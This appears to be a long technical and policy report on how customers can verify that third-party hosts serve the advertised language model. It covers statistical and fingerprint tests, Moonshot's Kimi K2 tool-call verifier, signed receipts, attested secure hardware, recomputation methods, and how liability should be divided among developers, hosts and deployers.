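A service that usually runs a model correctly may sometimes send a request to a badly configured machine. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a method from the Chinese technology company Tencent, separately measures the average and extreme differences between the served model and the original.

For the average, they send each of 12 short prompts to the host 50 times, ask for one token and count the answers. They compare the counts with the reference model's probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

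divergence = the sum of q × ln(q/p)

In this formula, q is how often the host's model gives a particular answer, and p is how often the reference model gives it. If the reference model's answer is "yes" 90% of the time and the host's is "yes" 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.04. If the host's is "yes" 50% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. The method also subtracts the small divergence that chance would produce between identical models.

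DeepSeek's official service scored −0.0007 against itself, which is effectively zero. All six third-party services tested differed significantly, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. When every third-party service fails, the size of each score is more useful than the pass-or-fail result. The results don't show that all six cheated, because the scores cover only 12 prompts and the team says it can't identify whether the weights, the precision or the serving software caused the difference.

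To look for extreme differences, the researchers had each service write 20 sequences of 500 tokens and measured how far each sequence deviated from the reference model's predictions. DigitalOcean's service produced the largest single deviation. It also passed 82.6% of the quarter of programming tasks with the least exposure to the model's output, and 13.6% of the quarter with the most. The researchers call the link between these two results exploratory. Longer tasks may be harder on any host, and they ran the two tests at different times.

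### Allowing for honest differences

These tests compare a host with one fixed reference, but honest hosts use different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that compares the host with a range of legitimate configurations. The test assumes that changing a setting tends to shift all the answers together, while substituting another model for some requests adds a few answers that look out of place.

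The tester runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each of the host's answers:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so unlikely tokens have high values. The program finds the temperature at which the batch looks most typical, then counts the answers that still have a z above 3. It flags the host only if that count is higher than unaltered copies of the model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 configurations, which include different temperatures, a default system prompt and penalties for repetition.

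One developer's own endpoint applied a penalty of about 1.5 for reusing words, and it passed only because the range of settings tested included such penalties. With a narrower range, the test would have wrongly indicated that the developer had replaced its own model with another.

TokenRhythm tested 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. With 200 requests, the test detected at least 69% of cases in which a host replaced 10% of its answers, in 13 of 16 settings. When the company adapted the equality and rank tests to tolerate the same range of configurations on short answers, the adapted tests never detected a 10% substitution.

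However, the new test never detected a 10% substitution when the previous version of a Qwen model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings, replaced the current one. Doubling the number of requests to 400 made no difference.

The 26 endpoints also weren't chosen at random. TokenRhythm judged their honesty from documentation and a short check of their settings, and excluded endpoints that ran at 4 bits, documented an added prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The clinic's host runs at 4 bits and adds a prompt, so the low false-alarm rate doesn't apply to it.

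### Fingerprints

A fingerprint test looks for a characteristic pattern of answers. LLMmap, the tool used in the study of shadow APIs, needs only three to eight questions per check, but its users must first build a profile of every model it should recognise. If a host uses a model that has no profile, the closest match will be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues point out that designers want fingerprints to survive fine-tuning and changes in how a host runs the model. This durability helps identify a model's origin but makes a fingerprint a poor test for alterations. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to tell four models from their 8-bit copies, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same approach had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy.

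Asking the model its name is even less reliable. Cai and colleagues found that models rarely gave their own size or precision correctly, and that a system prompt identifying them as Llama often made them give that name.

*KBF* (2026) instead uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where models of different sizes and ages tend to get different answers right. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money, and it raised no false alarms when comparing each endpoint with itself. The tester needs access to the official endpoint but not the weights.

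A model's choice of tools can also identify it. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and records which one it picks. Suppose the original picks them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the served model 40%, 50% and 10%. The squared differences between these shares add up to 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18. The test combines these sums across 20 tasks, with 50 requests each, and randomly shuffles the results to judge whether the total could be due to chance.

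The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and raised no false alarms when it compared each model with itself. The researchers also used it to compare nine OpenAI models bought through OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own service, and it accepted all nine as matches. An audit takes 1,000 requests and usually costs less than a dollar.

### Moonshot's test for Kimi K2 hosts

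Customers usually care more about whether the model does its job than about its output distribution. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests whether Kimi K2 calls tools correctly when different hosts serve it. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's official service.

The main measure is whether the host calls a tool when the official service does. A true positive (TP) is a request on which both call a tool. A false positive (FP) is one on which only the host does, and a false negative (FN) is one on which only the official service does. These counts give three scores:

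- **Precision** = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made
- **Recall** = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the official service's tool calls that the host also made
- **F1** = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

vLLM's results after its repairs show how this works. The program called tools on 1,325 requests and the official service on 1,274. The published scores imply that they agreed on about 1,086, which leaves 239 false positives and 188 false negatives. Precision is therefore 82.0%, recall is 85.2% and F1 is 83.6%.

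F1 measures only the decision to call a tool. The verifier also calculates schema accuracy, the share of tool calls that have the required form. If the clinic's drug-lookup tool needs a drug's name and a patient's weight, a call without the weight fails this check.

Moonshot based its pass mark for F1 on how much its own service varies. Repeated tests of the official service gave an average F1 of 84% and a low of 82.71%, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80% for the K2-0905 version. The official service's decisions change between runs on a fair number of requests, so a host can't reasonably be expected to score 100%.

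The table shows selected results for K2-0905 from November 15, 2025:

| Host or program | F1 | Tool calls | Valid tool calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official service | Reference | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.00% |
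| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |

Nebius called tools about half as often as the official service, so an assistant built on it would often have answered from memory when it should have looked something up. Groq also failed the F1 test, although every tool call it made was valid. A customer who checked only the format of the calls would have missed the problem.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a host degraded the model on purpose. vLLM scored low even though its volunteers had nothing to gain from a worse K2. Most of its remaining errors came from the model calling tools that appeared earlier in a conversation but weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's Enforcer component prevents these errors, and vLLM had no equivalent. SGLang, another open-source serving program, scored 73.13%, and four commercial hosts scored between 71.96% and 72.86%. Scores this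 close suggest that those hosts were running similar software that also lacked such a component, but the test can't confirm it.

Hosts that score near the pass mark need to be tested again. For the K2 Thinking model, Moonshot set the mark at 73%, and the host NovitaAI failed with 72.22%. The official service's scores varied, so a shortfall of less than one point could disappear in a second run. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the failure of the other host, Chutes, which scored 68.10% and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with the official service's 1,958.

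Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades, so customers have a reason to run the test themselves. It has published the program and half of the requests, and the evaluation tool EvalScope includes a version that uses these 2,000 public requests. Publication also makes it easier for a host to recognise the test if it wants to.

Moonshot released a broader version with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then tests image reading, visual reasoning, long mathematical answers, tool calls and programming. The long answers are meant to expose quantization damage and memory bugs that short tests can miss. According to Kimi, a full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host can manage that, but it is a lot for a small clinic-software firm, which could run only the tool-call test.

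The announcement promises a public leaderboard of hosts but gives scores only for Moonshot's own service. The November 2025 tables are therefore a useful example of the method but too old for choosing a host.

### The access each test needs

None of the tests below needs the host's cooperation. They differ mainly in what the tester must have as a reference:

| Test | Needed from the host | Needed as a reference | Requests to the host |
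|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' equality test | Text | As many answers from the weights or official endpoint | 200 to 250 per test |
| Zhu and colleagues' rank test | Text | Weights on the tester's computer | 100 |
| *API-TAIL* | Text | Weights on the tester's computer | 200 |
| Ventor-QTest | Text | A trusted service that reveals token probabilities | 600 short and 20 long |
| LLMmap | Text | Profiles of known models | 3 to 8 |
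| Wang and colleagues' tool test | Tool calls | Weights or official endpoint | 1,000 |
| Moonshot AI's verifier | Tool calls | Moonshot's recorded responses | 4,000, of which 2,000 are public |

A host can make testing easier by returning its token probabilities. The tester can compare these with the reference model's, which reveals small changes that may not show in the text. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest software method, though the probabilities vary a little between chips and programs. In March 2025, they found that Amazon Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned no token probabilities, and most other services returned only a few per token.

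### When only some answers are substituted

A reseller can save money and attract less attention by using a cheaper model for only some requests. Wu and colleagues simulated this for their test of 20 resellers by mixing the official models' answers with those of cheaper models, running 1,000 simulations for each mixture.

The results depended on which model was substituted. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced a quarter of the answers from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, the test flagged every simulation. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, the test flagged only 4.0% of simulations. It flagged 77.7% when Luna replaced half the answers, and all of them only when Luna replaced every answer.

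This is mostly because Luna usually scored less than 20 points below Astra, even when it answered every question. Replacing a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's would therefore usually lower the score by less than 5 points, or about six answers out of 125, and chance can easily produce a gap that small. The researchers add that Luna may know more than Astra about recent events, which some of the questions covered.

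In real use, the test may be weaker than these figures suggest. Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers that they later put into the mixtures, so the questions suited those substitutes unusually well. But the test raised no false alarms in 2,000 simulations that compared the official services with themselves, so a flag is much better evidence of substitution than a pass is of a match.

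Wang and colleagues' tool test has a similar limit. It detected that GPT-4o-mini was replacing GPT-4o when GPT-4o answered no more than 40% of requests, but the service passed once GPT-4o answered half of them.

### Hosts that recognise a test

Cai and colleagues argue that no software test is reliable against a host determined to cheat. They found that the equality test lost almost all its power when an 8-bit copy supplied only 20% of the answers. Standard benchmarks did little better, because 8-bit copies usually scored close to the originals. A host could also blame a low score on an undisclosed temperature setting.

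One serious objection to these tests is that a host that recognises a published test question can send it to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The customer then gets a perfect test result, even though its other requests never reach the genuine model.

Later work has answered part of this criticism. The test from TokenRhythm often catches a 10% substitution, though its experiments substituted a different model rather than an 8-bit copy. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations, which are harder to recognise than benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's choice of tools, and it passed on tasks it was trained on but failed on new ones. An auditor who keeps writing new questions therefore makes cheating harder.

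New questions can't guarantee that a host won't detect a test, because it could learn to recognise the general type of question. Tests are good at finding mistakes and careless fraud, but a host that wants to prove its honesty to a suspicious customer needs something stronger, such as secure hardware.

### Hidden prompts and false accusations

Honest hosts also have reason to worry that these tests will lead to false claims of substitution. Wang and colleagues took five small models and, without changing the weights, added one of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant" or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. They tested each prompted model against the same model with no system prompt, so any finding that the model had been substituted would be false.

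| Test | False accusations in 15 trials |
|---|---|
| Equality test | 10 |
| Rank test | 8 |
| LLMmap, adapted for this comparison | 3 |
| Tool test | 1 |

The single added space made the equality test flag three of the five models. The test had correctly detected a change in the distribution of answers, but this did not show that the host had used a different model.

Wang and colleagues compared token counts at 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% did not follow the model's official chat template, in some cases because of hidden prompts. They then ran three of the tests on nine endpoints. The equality test accepted one endpoint, the rank test two and the tool test seven. Nobody outside the hosts knows which results were correct. The tool test may have correctly accepted endpoints with harmless hidden prompts, or it may have missed changes that the other tests detected.

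The tool test doesn't fully solve the clinic's problem either. Its one false positive came with the longest prompt tested, and the clinic's host adds a prompt of 1,500 tokens, about 30 times as long. A prompt that long could easily change which tools a model tends to use.

A fair test therefore requires the host to disclose its prompt. The tester can then give the reference model the same prompt, which rules out the prompt as the cause of any difference between them. If the host keeps the prompt secret, a failed test could mean that the host substituted a cheaper model or only that the prompt includes a harmless instruction to be polite, and the host can't clear itself without revealing the prompt. An auditor with access to the prompt could run the comparison and report only the result.

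### A test plan for the clinic

The same reasoning applies to the host's other changes. Each one that the tester can copy into the reference removes a possible explanation for a difference:

| Reference | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Developer's 16-bit weights | Any of the four changes, or an undisclosed one |
| The same weights with the host's prompt | Quantization, the filter, fine-tuning or an undisclosed change |
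| A 4-bit copy with the host's prompt and filter | Fine-tuning or an undisclosed change |
| The host's own fine-tuned 4-bit weights with its prompt and filter | An undisclosed change, or a difference in software or settings |

The firm can make the first comparison without the host's help, and it should, because the result shows how much the service differs from the model whose published results the firm relied on. The last comparison requires the host's private weights, so only an auditor with confidential access could make it.

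For its regular checks, the firm could use 300 dose questions and 300 harmful requests, as many as the host used in its own tests, and write new ones each time in the style of nurses' real questions. It should run the checks every month and after each notice of a change. If refusals fell from 81% to 70% between two runs, the firm would have good reason to stop using the service for risky questions while it asked the host to explain the drop, whether or not anyone had substituted the model.

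## Proving what was run with signatures and secure hardware

A host that recognises test questions can pass any test of its answers, so a suspicious customer needs evidence with every answer. Signatures can show, with little overhead, who vouched for an answer and which rewrites each company admits to. Proving which weights produced an answer requires either hardware that the host can't tamper with or a second run of the same calculation.

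### Signed receipts for each rewrite

AEX, a protocol that Guan proposed in March 2026, adds a signed record to ordinary requests and answers. Suppose the clinic's aggregator adds a prompt, "Give all doses in metric units", to a nurse's question. With AEX, the exchange would go as follows, with hashes shortened to four characters:

1. The firm's application asks for a signed answer and includes a random number. It can mark the signature as required, so that a service that can't sign returns an error.
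2. The application hashes its request and gets 3fa1.
3. The aggregator adds its prompt, which changes the hash to 9c40. It signs a receipt stating that it turned 3fa1 into 9c40 under a named rule, such as "metric-units/v1".
4. The host checks the receipt, runs the model on the new request and hashes the answer, which gives 6b2e.
5. The host signs a record that links 3fa1, 9c40 and 6b2e and includes the aggregator's receipt.
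6. The application hashes its own request and the answer it received, checks both signatures and rejects the answer if anything doesn't match.

If the aggregator also shortened the answer, it would have to sign a second receipt linking 6b2e to the hash of the shorter version. An edit without a receipt would cause a mismatch. The firm can limit the check to chosen parts of the request, so that a harmless tracking number doesn't trigger a rejection. It can also record that a field was absent, so that nobody can add it unnoticed.

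The receipt contains a hash and the name of a rule, but not the added prompt. If the aggregator publishes its exact changes, the firm can apply them to its own copy of the request and check that the result hashes to 9c40. Otherwise the firm knows only that the aggregator rewrote something.

AEX does not prove which weights the host used or that there was no hidden prompt, and it can't stop a signer from lying. The clinic's host could sign for request 9c40, secretly add its own 1,500-token prompt and run its fine-tuned 4-bit model, and every check would still pass. Guan also warns that a valid receipt doesn't show that a rewrite was reasonable.

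Hashes can leak information too. Anyone who sees the hash of a short question can hash likely questions until one matches, which threatens privacy if the question concerns a patient. The random number in the first step reduces this risk.

Guan tested AEX on one computer with a simulated model. All 100 timed runs passed verification, which typically took between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds. The test shows that the protocol works and needs little computation, but not how well it would work between companies that use different software.

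### Routes the customer approves in advance

An aggregator can also ignore a customer's wishes without changing the text, by sending the request to another host. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The program that reads requests and chooses hosts runs in secure hardware, a sealed area of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. The aggregator's other software handles accounts and quotas but receives only encrypted text.

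The customer sends a contract with each request. It lists the permitted routes, each with a host, a model, an account and a web address. It also sets out which routes may be tried first, which failures justify a fallback, how many attempts the gateway may make and what prices apply. The aggregator has a signed policy of its own, and the program does only what both documents allow.

Suppose the firm chooses host A and permits host B only after a temporary failure, such as a timeout:

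| What happened | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A answered | Accepted | A is the first choice |
| A timed out, then B answered | Accepted | The contract allows this fallback |
| B answered without any attempt at A | Rejected | B may not come first |
| A failed permanently, then B answered | Rejected | The contract doesn't allow a fallback after this kind of failure |
| A timed out, then B answered from an unlisted address | Rejected | The address is part of the route |

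When the answer is complete, the program signs an account of every attempt, with a hash of the full answer, the host's token counts and the charge:

charge = (input price × uncached input tokens + cached price × cached tokens + output price × output tokens) / 1,000,000

At hypothetical prices per million tokens of $0.50 for uncached input, $0.05 for cached input and $2 for output, a request with 200 uncached, 1,500 cached and 300 output tokens costs about 0.08 cents. The firm's software recalculates the cost and rejects a bill that differs. The software can't detect a dishonest token count, and the design doesn't check which model the host ran.

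The aggregator could withhold the signed account after delivering the answer, so the clinic's application should wait for the account before doing anything irreversible, such as changing a patient's record.

Wang and Tian measured the overhead on an ordinary Apple computer with a simulated host. Compared with a plain gateway, theirs added 0.442 milliseconds to the time within which 95% of requests finished. With 32 requests at once, it added about 1.5 milliseconds. Its peak capacity was 21% lower than the plain gateway's. They also ran a prototype in Amazon's secure hardware, where it completed 30 live requests, typically in about 3.3 seconds each. The contracts in this live test each allowed only one route, so they tested fallbacks only with simulated hosts.

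Xie and colleagues put less of the gateway into secure hardware. Their protected program passes requests and answers along unchanged, in only 851 lines of code. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to small requests. The customer's software checks the program before sending any text, which prevents the aggregator from reading a prompt or inserting code into a tool call. The aggregator can still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece of an answer, and other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns.

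With either design, the clinic-software firm could confirm that its aggregator had acted properly, but it could not detect any of the host's four changes, because the host makes them after the request has left the gateway.

### How secure hardware identifies a model

To cover the host as well, the model itself has to run in secure hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, the operating system can't read a TEE's memory, nobody can use debugging tools to watch or alter the program, and the TEE can produce a signed document, called an attestation, showing what code it is running.

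A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The processor hashes the program as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
2. The program creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
3. The processor signs an attestation containing the measurement, the program's public key and a random number from the customer, which prevents the host from reusing an old attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the chip maker's signature and compares the measurement with that of the published program.
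5. The customer encrypts its request so that only that program can read it. The program can sign its answer with a key it created in the protected area, a method that io.net's *Verification guide* describes for a commercial service.

A large model needs a graphics chip as well as an ordinary processor, so both must support this protection. The weights need a separate check, because the program loads them from a disk after it starts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service whose measured program contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration. If any file doesn't match its hash, the program doesn't load the model. The host can't change the expected hashes without changing the measurement.

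The same approach can cover an added prompt. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the signed statement ties the output to the model, the inputs and a fixed system prompt. If the clinic's host used this design, it couldn't add or change a prompt without changing the statement.

If the host keeps its fine-tuned weights private, the firm can't compare their hash with any public file, so it can tell only whether the weights have changed. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an audit program that runs a benchmark in secure hardware and certifies the score for weights with a particular hash. The clinic's host could then keep its weights private and still prove how many harmful requests they refused.

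### Costs and weaknesses of secure hardware

Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one Nvidia H100 chip, with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 3% fewer tokens per second. With one request at a time, it produced 15% fewer, and the first token arrived after 71 milliseconds instead of 65. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) found the added delay negligible for models with around 32 billion weights or more. *OpenPcc* (2026) reports that checking attestations adds a few milliseconds per request if the customer's software can reuse a recent check.

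A valid attestation shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read the program to find out whether it is safe. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in their short relay program and asked two AI coding tools to look for them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. A complete program for serving models is much longer, so a reviewer could more easily miss a flaw.

The customer must also trust the chip maker and the physical security of the building. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the attack requires physical access to the server and can also compromise the attestation of Nvidia chips, which would let someone run a model outside the protected area and still pass the check. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*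 (2025), the attacker must also control the operating system.

These conditions would stop most outsiders, but a host that owns its servers meets both. The equipment costs under $1,000, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, so it isn't a serious obstacle either. An attestation is therefore more convincing if the host rents its servers from a cloud company that keeps customers out of the building and has nothing to gain from helping one of them cheat.

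### Services already on sale

Several companies already sell access to models in secure hardware. Tinfoil (2026) publishes a commitment to the exact weights it serves, which its customers' software can check on each request. Cohere, which develops its own models, offers a service that attests both the processor and the graphics chip. Chutes' *Private inference* page listed 18 models in November 2026.

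Phala's *Private Inference* page describes a gateway that returns a signed receipt for each request. Phala also sells through OpenRouter, so customers can get a protected model through an aggregator. Prices needn't be high. Phala's *GPT OSS 20B* page lists OpenAI's small open-weight model at $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens.

The services are still unreliable. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public set of checks on such services, reports that requests for an attestation timed out or returned nothing for some models from the company Venice. It also warns that passing a check doesn't guarantee end-to-end privacy.

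Customers can easily mistake the presence of an attestation for proof. Chutes allows web pages to state that the evidence has the expected format, but not that the attestation passed unless someone has verified the signatures. The clinic-software firm should verify them in its own application rather than rely on a badge on the host's website.

### Recomputing the answer

Another way to check a host is to repeat its calculation. This is difficult because a model's next token depends partly on random numbers. But computers generate these numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a tester who knows the seed can reproduce them. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, uses this fact.

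Many serving programs give each possible token a total and pick the highest:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

Suppose the next token is a dose, the temperature is 1 and the original model gives "5" a score of 8.0 and "10" a score of 7.7. The seed produces the random numbers 0.2 for "5" and 0.9 for "10", so the totals are 8.2 and 8.6, and the host should return "10". If it returned "5", the tester records a gap of 0.4. A single small gap can come from harmless rounding differences between chips, so the tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest servers.

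When both sides run the same model, more than 98% of tokens match. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion weights, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory or its weights in 8 bits, took thousands of tokens to detect. The rank test can't reliably distinguish 8-bit copies of the weights from the original.

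Checking an answer also takes less computation than generating it, because the tester's model can read the finished answer in one pass instead of writing it token by token. A customer can check just a random sample of answers, since the checks will eventually expose a host that always runs a 4-bit copy.

The tester needs the weights, the host's method of choosing tokens and a way to set the seed. The last two don't matter at temperature zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score, so anyone can already use the method to test a company that hosts an open-weight model. But a dishonest host could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero. To prevent this, hosts would have to let customers set the seed for ordinary requests, which vLLM already supports.

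A server can also differ from the reference when its weights are unaltered. One such server, running Hugging Face's software, differed about as much as a server with 8-bit working memory did, so the tester has to decide how much difference to accept.

In a related method, Activation-DiFR, the host sends a compressed sample of the model's internal calculations with each answer, and the tester recomputes it. The method needs only two tokens to detect a 4-bit copy. But the host could generate the text some other way, then run the genuine model over it to produce a valid sample. This would remove most of the savings from using a cheaper model, so the method works best against hosts that cheat to save money.

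In principle, a host could avoid both secure hardware and recomputation with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the model's weights. These proofs have been too slow to be practical. One system that *DiFR* cites needed 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or more than 18 days for an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) presents a cryptographic protocol that it describes as efficient, so these older figures may soon be out of date.

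### The methods compared

| Method | What it proves | Who must cooperate | Cost | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Who signed for an answer, and which rewrites they declared | Every company that signs | 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify | Prototype; Phala sells a gateway with signed receipts |
| Wang and Tian's gateway | The aggregator used only approved routes and prices | Aggregator | 0.4 to 1.5 milliseconds; 21% lower peak capacity | Prototype |
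| Model in secure hardware | A known program loaded files with known hashes | Host and chip makers | 3% to 15% fewer tokens per second | Several services on sale |
| Token-DiFR | The answers fit the weights the tester holds | Nobody at temperature zero; otherwise the host | One pass of the model over each answer checked | Free program; customers can use it with existing hosts |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The host did the exact calculation | Host | About 13 minutes per token in one older system | Research only |

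For the clinic-software firm, the methods would reveal different changes:

| Method | 4-bit weights | Added prompt | Medical filter | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | No | Only if the host signs a receipt | Only if the host signs a receipt | No |
| Wang and Tian's gateway | No | No | No | No |
| Model in secure hardware | Yes, if the firm can see the measured configuration | Yes, if the signed statement covers prompts | Yes, if the filter is in the measured program | The hash differs from the developer's, but quantization would also cause this |
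| Token-DiFR with the developer's weights | Causes a mismatch | Causes a mismatch | Causes a mismatch when the filter acts | Causes a mismatch |

The firm could not use Token-DiFR to determine which change had caused a mismatch. An auditor with the host's prompt and private weights could rule out the disclosed changes one at a time, as with the tests of answers. Secure hardware gives a more specific result, but the firm would need the host's conversion records to interpret an unfamiliar hash.

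### Should the law require proof?

The best argument for requiring attested hardware is that a dishonest host can evade both disclosure and testing, but would have to break properly attested hardware to evade it, because the evidence covers ordinary requests as well as tests. The loss of speed is modest, and companies already sell such services at low prices. The same hardware can also prevent a clinic's host from reading patients' details.

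But a general requirement would be premature. AEX still lacks independent implementations and a shared set of tests, and some commercial services can't reliably produce an attestation. A regulator would also have to decide which measurements, chips and buildings to trust before it could judge whether a proof was valid.

Small hosts would also bear most of the burden. They would need recent graphics chips, such as Nvidia's Hopper generation or later, and staff who could maintain the attested software. A small host with its own servers might meet these requirements and still not convince anyone, because it has physical access to the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the researchers behind WireTap, an earlier attack, advised networks not to trust arbitrary operators. A law based on that advice would push hosts towards renting from a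 few large cloud companies.

Proving which program ran would also do little about honest mistakes. The faulty template that disrupted Kimi K2's tool calls would have passed attestation if the measured program contained it. Ordinary testing finds such problems more easily.

A sensible first step would be to require hosts to sign their disclosures and let customers set the seed. Neither needs special hardware, and a signed false statement would be useful evidence in a dispute. Once regulators have agreed on how to check secure hardware, they could require it only for services where a hidden change could injure someone.

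Without waiting for a law, the clinic-software firm could buy the developer's original model from a host that already offers attestation and add medical instructions in its own application. It would lose the current host's fine-tuning, but it has no proof that the fine-tuning helps.

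## Dividing responsibility between developer, intermediary and deployer

If the clinic's AI assistant recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse acts on it, each company involved can blame another. The developer trained the model, the host changed it, the aggregator chose the host, and the firm sold the result to the clinic. Lawmakers can decide which company must test and document a change before anyone is injured, and which must compensate the patient afterwards. These need not be the same company. The host may be best placed to test its 4-bit copy, while the patient may find it easier to claim from the firm whose name is on the screen.

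### Whom rules should bind before harm occurs

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies for "downstream developers", its term for anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model. The clinic's host fits this definition.

Regulators could impose duties directly on modifiers, from registering and updating the model's documentation to testing the altered model. The best argument for this is that regulators would not have to wait for the developer before acting against a company that had removed a model's safeguards. The main objection is the number of companies involved. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Small companies might leave the market or ignore the rules, and regulators could not inspect every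 company. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to notice what it has damaged.

Regulators could instead make developers limit what others do to their models. A developer might check its customers' identities, watch for dangerous fine-tuning, or block any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original training compute. Developers are few and well funded, and several already do some of this. But they can't do most of it once anyone can download the weights. Where they have control, they might protect themselves by forbidding harmless changes, which would also protect them from competitors.

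Under the lightest policy, governments would add no new duties, but would publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, applies to companies that modify models. Tort law can deal with dangers that nobody predicted, and it costs careful companies little because it applies only after somebody is hurt. However, the injured person usually has to prove that a company was careless and that this caused the injury, despite having far less information than the company. Courts also develop tort law slowly.

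Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now and, when they regulate developers of powerful models, require those developers to consider how others might modify the models. They recommend regulating modifiers only if harm continues, and then only those that change an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reason to think they have made it unacceptably dangerous. These modifiers would have to register and show that their changes were safe.

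Verified examples of harm from modified models are scarce, but this is weak evidence of safety because, as the researchers acknowledge, it is hard to link an injury to a modification. The scarcity is also the argument for waiting to regulate, but if hosts hide their changes, nobody will find the examples that are supposed to trigger regulation.

The proposed rules probably wouldn't cover the clinic's host anyway, because they mainly target the most capable models. A wrong dose is also a different kind of danger from help with a biological weapon. For accidental harm, Williams and colleagues suggest keeping up-to-date information about the model and its modifications available to every company in the chain, which would suit the clinic better.

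### Altered drugs and modified aircraft

Other industries already have rules for when a changed product needs new checks. The maker of a generic drug must show regulators that the drug is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and the UK, the maker of an approved drug can notify regulators of a minor change but needs their approval before a major one.

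Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. The applicant must show how the modification affects the whole aircraft, because a part that is safe on its own can still make the aircraft unsafe. An extensive redesign may require a new type certificate.

Applied to AI, a tiered system might let a host simply announce an 8-bit conversion but require it to test a fine-tuned medical model before offering it. The aircraft rule also supports testing the finished service rather than each change separately. Williams and colleagues also cite food law, which requires each business to know who supplied an ingredient and who bought it. An aggregator could easily meet a similar requirement because it already records which host answers each request.

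The comparison is weaker on two points. Drug regulators agree on how to measure equivalence, whereas no set of questions establishes that two language models are equally safe. Regulators also approve the original drug or aircraft, but none approved the clinic's base model, so a host could prove that its copy was equivalent to the original even if the original had always been bad at dosing.

### What companies and open-source groups want

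Hosts, open-source groups and trade associations have also proposed ways to divide responsibility. In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), Microsoft, which hosts other companies' models, proposed separate duties for those who run applications, powerful models and data centres. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were. Under this proposal, hosts have responsibilities, but these mostly concern who uses a model rather than what the host does to it.

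BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association to which Microsoft belongs, argued in *AI Developers and Deployers: An Important Distinction* (2023) that developers know how they built a system and deployers know how they use it, so the two should have different duties. The argument is sound, but a host that quantizes another developer's model and sells the answers does not fit neatly into either group.

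*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a 2023 joint submission by Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and other organisations, asked lawmakers to make clear that publishing open components in a public repository does not make the publisher subject to the Act's duties. Its best argument is that volunteers can't do a manufacturer's paperwork and would stop sharing their work. That argument does not apply to a company that downloads a free model, changes it and charges for access.

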